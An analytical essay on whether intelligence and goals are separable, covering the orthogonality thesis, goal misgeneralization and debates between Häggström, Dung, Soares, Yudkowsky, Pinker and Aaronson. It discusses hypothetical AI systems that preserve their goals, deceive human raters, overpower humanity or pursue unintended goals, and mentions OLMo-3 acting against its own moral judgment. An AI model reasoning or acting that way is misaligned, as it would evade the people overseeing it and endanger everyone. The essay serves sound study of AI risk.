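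Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual stories about AI catastrophe, this machine can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but it never works out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They call this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can think broadly enough to reach the first conclusion couldn't reach the others.

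### Thinking about a goal without adopting it

The most direct reply is Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps its current goal.

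The machine could still change its goal in unusual circumstances. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the powerful machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the paperclip maker obeys, the powerful machine will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It has used only means-ends reasoning to think about its final goal and revise it.

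Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A brilliant machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe it is. The same might apply to "killing all humans has negative utility". If utility means games of Go won, the claim is false when killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may accept the claim and still not care.

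Dung similarly argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might therefore write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on their conclusions.

People can reason about a goal without being moved by it. A chess player works out what the opponent ought to do without wanting the opponent to win. Similarly, OLMo-3 often did what it had judged to be wrong in the hospital scenario, although a small model's behavior under pressure is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

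According to *moral internalism*, sincerely believing that you ought to do something gives you some motivation to do it, which makes moral judgments different from judgments about chess. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence might have to behave morally if internalism were true, there were objective moral facts, and any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them. The motivation would also have to override its other goals. Two of these assumptions have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of them accepted or leaned toward objective moral facts, and 41 percent toward internalism.

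Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists accept that some people can discuss ethics expertly and feel no pull to behave well, but they say these people aren't making genuine moral judgments or don't fully mean what they say. By the same reasoning, a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone wouldn't really have judged that killing was wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

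This defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be moral by definition, but it leaves open a claim about how minds develop. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and to other kinds of evidence may depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths also have other cognitive deficits. If machines learn in the same way, immoral superintelligences might be possible but rare. Dung's distinction between understanding and caring doesn't rule this out, because the same training could produce both.

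Häggström's reply also depends on the machine having a stable final goal, and he admits that assuming one is partly circular. People often change what they care about, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their final goals are. A machine with many vague and conflicting goals might be more like a person than like the paperclip maker. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a useful description of three possibilities. Reflection might let a mind settle on almost any goal, lead every mind to the same goal, or lead to one of a limited number of goals depending on where the mind started.

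The equivocation is easier to repair. Both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at bringing about chosen outcomes in many settings, including whatever knowledge of ethics helps with that, but not the motivation to be good. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) had already suggested something similar in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, where they replaced "superintelligence" with "superoptimizer", partly because people associate intelligence with other good qualities. They discuss an AI researcher who had argued that machines might be more moral than people, citing lower crime rates among people with higher IQs. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a similar assumption that better performance brings better morals.

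After this repair, Müller and Cannon's first premise no longer follows from picturing a mind like ours but better at everything. It needs an argument that a machine could be skilled enough, at enough things, to escape human control. AlphaGo shows that superhuman skill at one task isn't sufficient.

### Reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Another argument for AI risk that depends on separating skill from goals is about training. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted in 2022 that "capabilities generalizes better than alignment", where an aligned system is one that pursues the goals its developers intended. He expects that at some point a system will become very good at tasks far outside its training, while whatever made it behave well in training stops working.

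MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that when a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so different kinds of training push systems toward it. Nothing similar pushes them toward one goal, because a system can pursue a wrong goal without making any false predictions.

Suppose a company trains two delivery robots in a city where the shortest route is always also the best lit. One robot learns to seek short routes and the other learns to seek well-lit ones. They make the same deliveries and earn the same rewards. If either robot's map wrongly shows a closed bridge as open, the robot arrives late and corrects the map, but no delivery in this city can show which robot has the intended goal. The company then moves both robots to a city where the shortest routes are dark. Both still read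 maps well and avoid closed bridges, but the second robot now takes long detours along well-lit streets.

The company could have prevented this by including dark streets in the training. Training can correct goals as well as beliefs, but only if somebody notices the problem and penalizes it, whereas a closed bridge delays the robot whether or not anyone is watching. *AGI Ruin* argues that human oversight will be unreliable for advanced systems, because people who rate a system's behavior make systematic errors and a capable system could deceive them.

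Both essays rely heavily on one historical case, human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. The skills people evolved carried over to entirely new tasks, such as building rockets, but people also invented contraception, and their behavior stopped tracking the "goal" of the process that produced them. One case is weak evidence, and Soares grants that human developers, unlike evolution, can foresee such problems and adjust the training.

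Commenters on *Sharp left turn discourse* add that developers can give AI systems far more detailed guidance than evolution gave us, and that goals based on concepts such as human flourishing may carry over better than crude drives such as hunger. The post's author answers that nobody knows whether such goals would survive in a system that keeps revising its concepts and discovering new options.

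People also disagree about how to interpret current models' moral knowledge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a simple agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and argues that no known failure of this kind comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Soares had said in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, a language model sometimes picked up a useless key, which supports Soares because it suggests that being able to explain a mistake may not prevent it. But the experiment doesn't answer the argument about catastrophe, because wasting a few steps on a key is far less serious than seizing power.

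The generalization argument relies on a fairly narrow sense of capability, meaning skills that agents can correct through experience and that are useful for very different goals. An accurate map helps both robots, so people who disagree about the best route can agree that one map is better than another. The same holds for most knowledge of how the world works and what an action will cause. By Blackwell's theorem, extra information can't hurt an agent that uses it well, whatever its goal.

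The argument is much weaker when success depends on values. Suppose the city asks two AI advisers which streets to close to traffic. They make identical forecasts of noise, accidents and travel times, but one recommends closing ten streets and the other none, because they weigh quiet and speed differently. No traffic measurement can show which adviser is better. If "capable" means giving good advice, then capability includes having the right priorities, and the argument implies that this part should generalize no better than alignment does. So even if a system's forecasts keep improving, we can't conclude from that alone that it will become an excellent judge of public policy.

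### The skills a catastrophe would take

Defenders of the risk argument can accept all this, because a machine doesn't need good judgment about everything to be dangerous. Soares mentions mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology. Dung observes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than humans in some strategically important domains, even if it isn't a superintelligence. These domains plausibly include science, persuasion and acquiring resources, the last of which is useful for most final goals. A machine doesn't have to share our values to find out whether a pathogen spreads, whether a guard opens the door or whether a payment has arrived.

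Sceptics can reply that some of these skills also involve contested judgment. Scientists have to decide which ideas deserve more work, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this. Computers can check mathematical proofs, but few other fields have anything similar. In the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse*, the author expects future systems to be able to judge whether ideas make sense, as people can, even in fields like economics and philosophy. A sceptic could fairly ask how systems would learn to do this if experts disagree.

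Whether a machine needs good judgment about what matters in science depends on its goal. If the goal is to write an important paper, success depends on what people consider important. A machine trying to build a weapon can be wrong about what matters in science as long as the weapon works. Poor judgment would still slow it down by leading it into dead ends, but these are mistakes about means, which failed experiments can eventually correct.

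Similarly, contested judgment limits how well an AI can advise people more than how well it can manipulate them. The same author points out that an AI explaining a complicated subject has to choose which facts are relevant and which comparisons capture what matters, and these choices depend on values. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants honest advice from a machine that knows much more than they do. Manipulation is easier because the AI only has to predict which presentation will work. Costello and colleagues, for example, could measure how far models shifted belief in conspiracy theories without agreeing on how to present the theories fairly.

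A broader objection is that no single kind of intelligence could supply all these skills. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022). He defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and argues that any definition has to specify the goal, because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect better and better gadgets rather than a superintelligence.

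Pinker is right that intelligence must be measured against a goal, but the skills for different goals can still overlap. Deliberately losing a basketball game without getting caught takes much of the skill that winning does, as does losing at chess on purpose. The risk argument depends only on this overlap, not on a single correct scale of intelligence.

Aaronson says he has no definition of general intelligence and instead offers the example of a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such simulations, including ones of the mathematician John von Neumann and the novelist Jane Austen, would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth. Aaronson thinks nearly anyone would call them superintelligent.

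Pinker replies that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, which Pinker considers neither farsighted nor practical. Producing such opinions in seconds instead of years wouldn't make them wiser. This is a fair objection to a single scale of intelligence, but it does little to reduce concern about risk, because a machine as gifted at physics as Einstein could design a terrible weapon even if its political judgment were poor.

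Pinker's point about experiments is a stronger reason to think the danger is limited. New theories need evidence from particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials, which takes time to collect however fast the theorist thinks, so scientists who worked a thousand times faster wouldn't speed up science by the same factor. A machine that has to test its ideas against the world would face the same delay, whatever its final goal.
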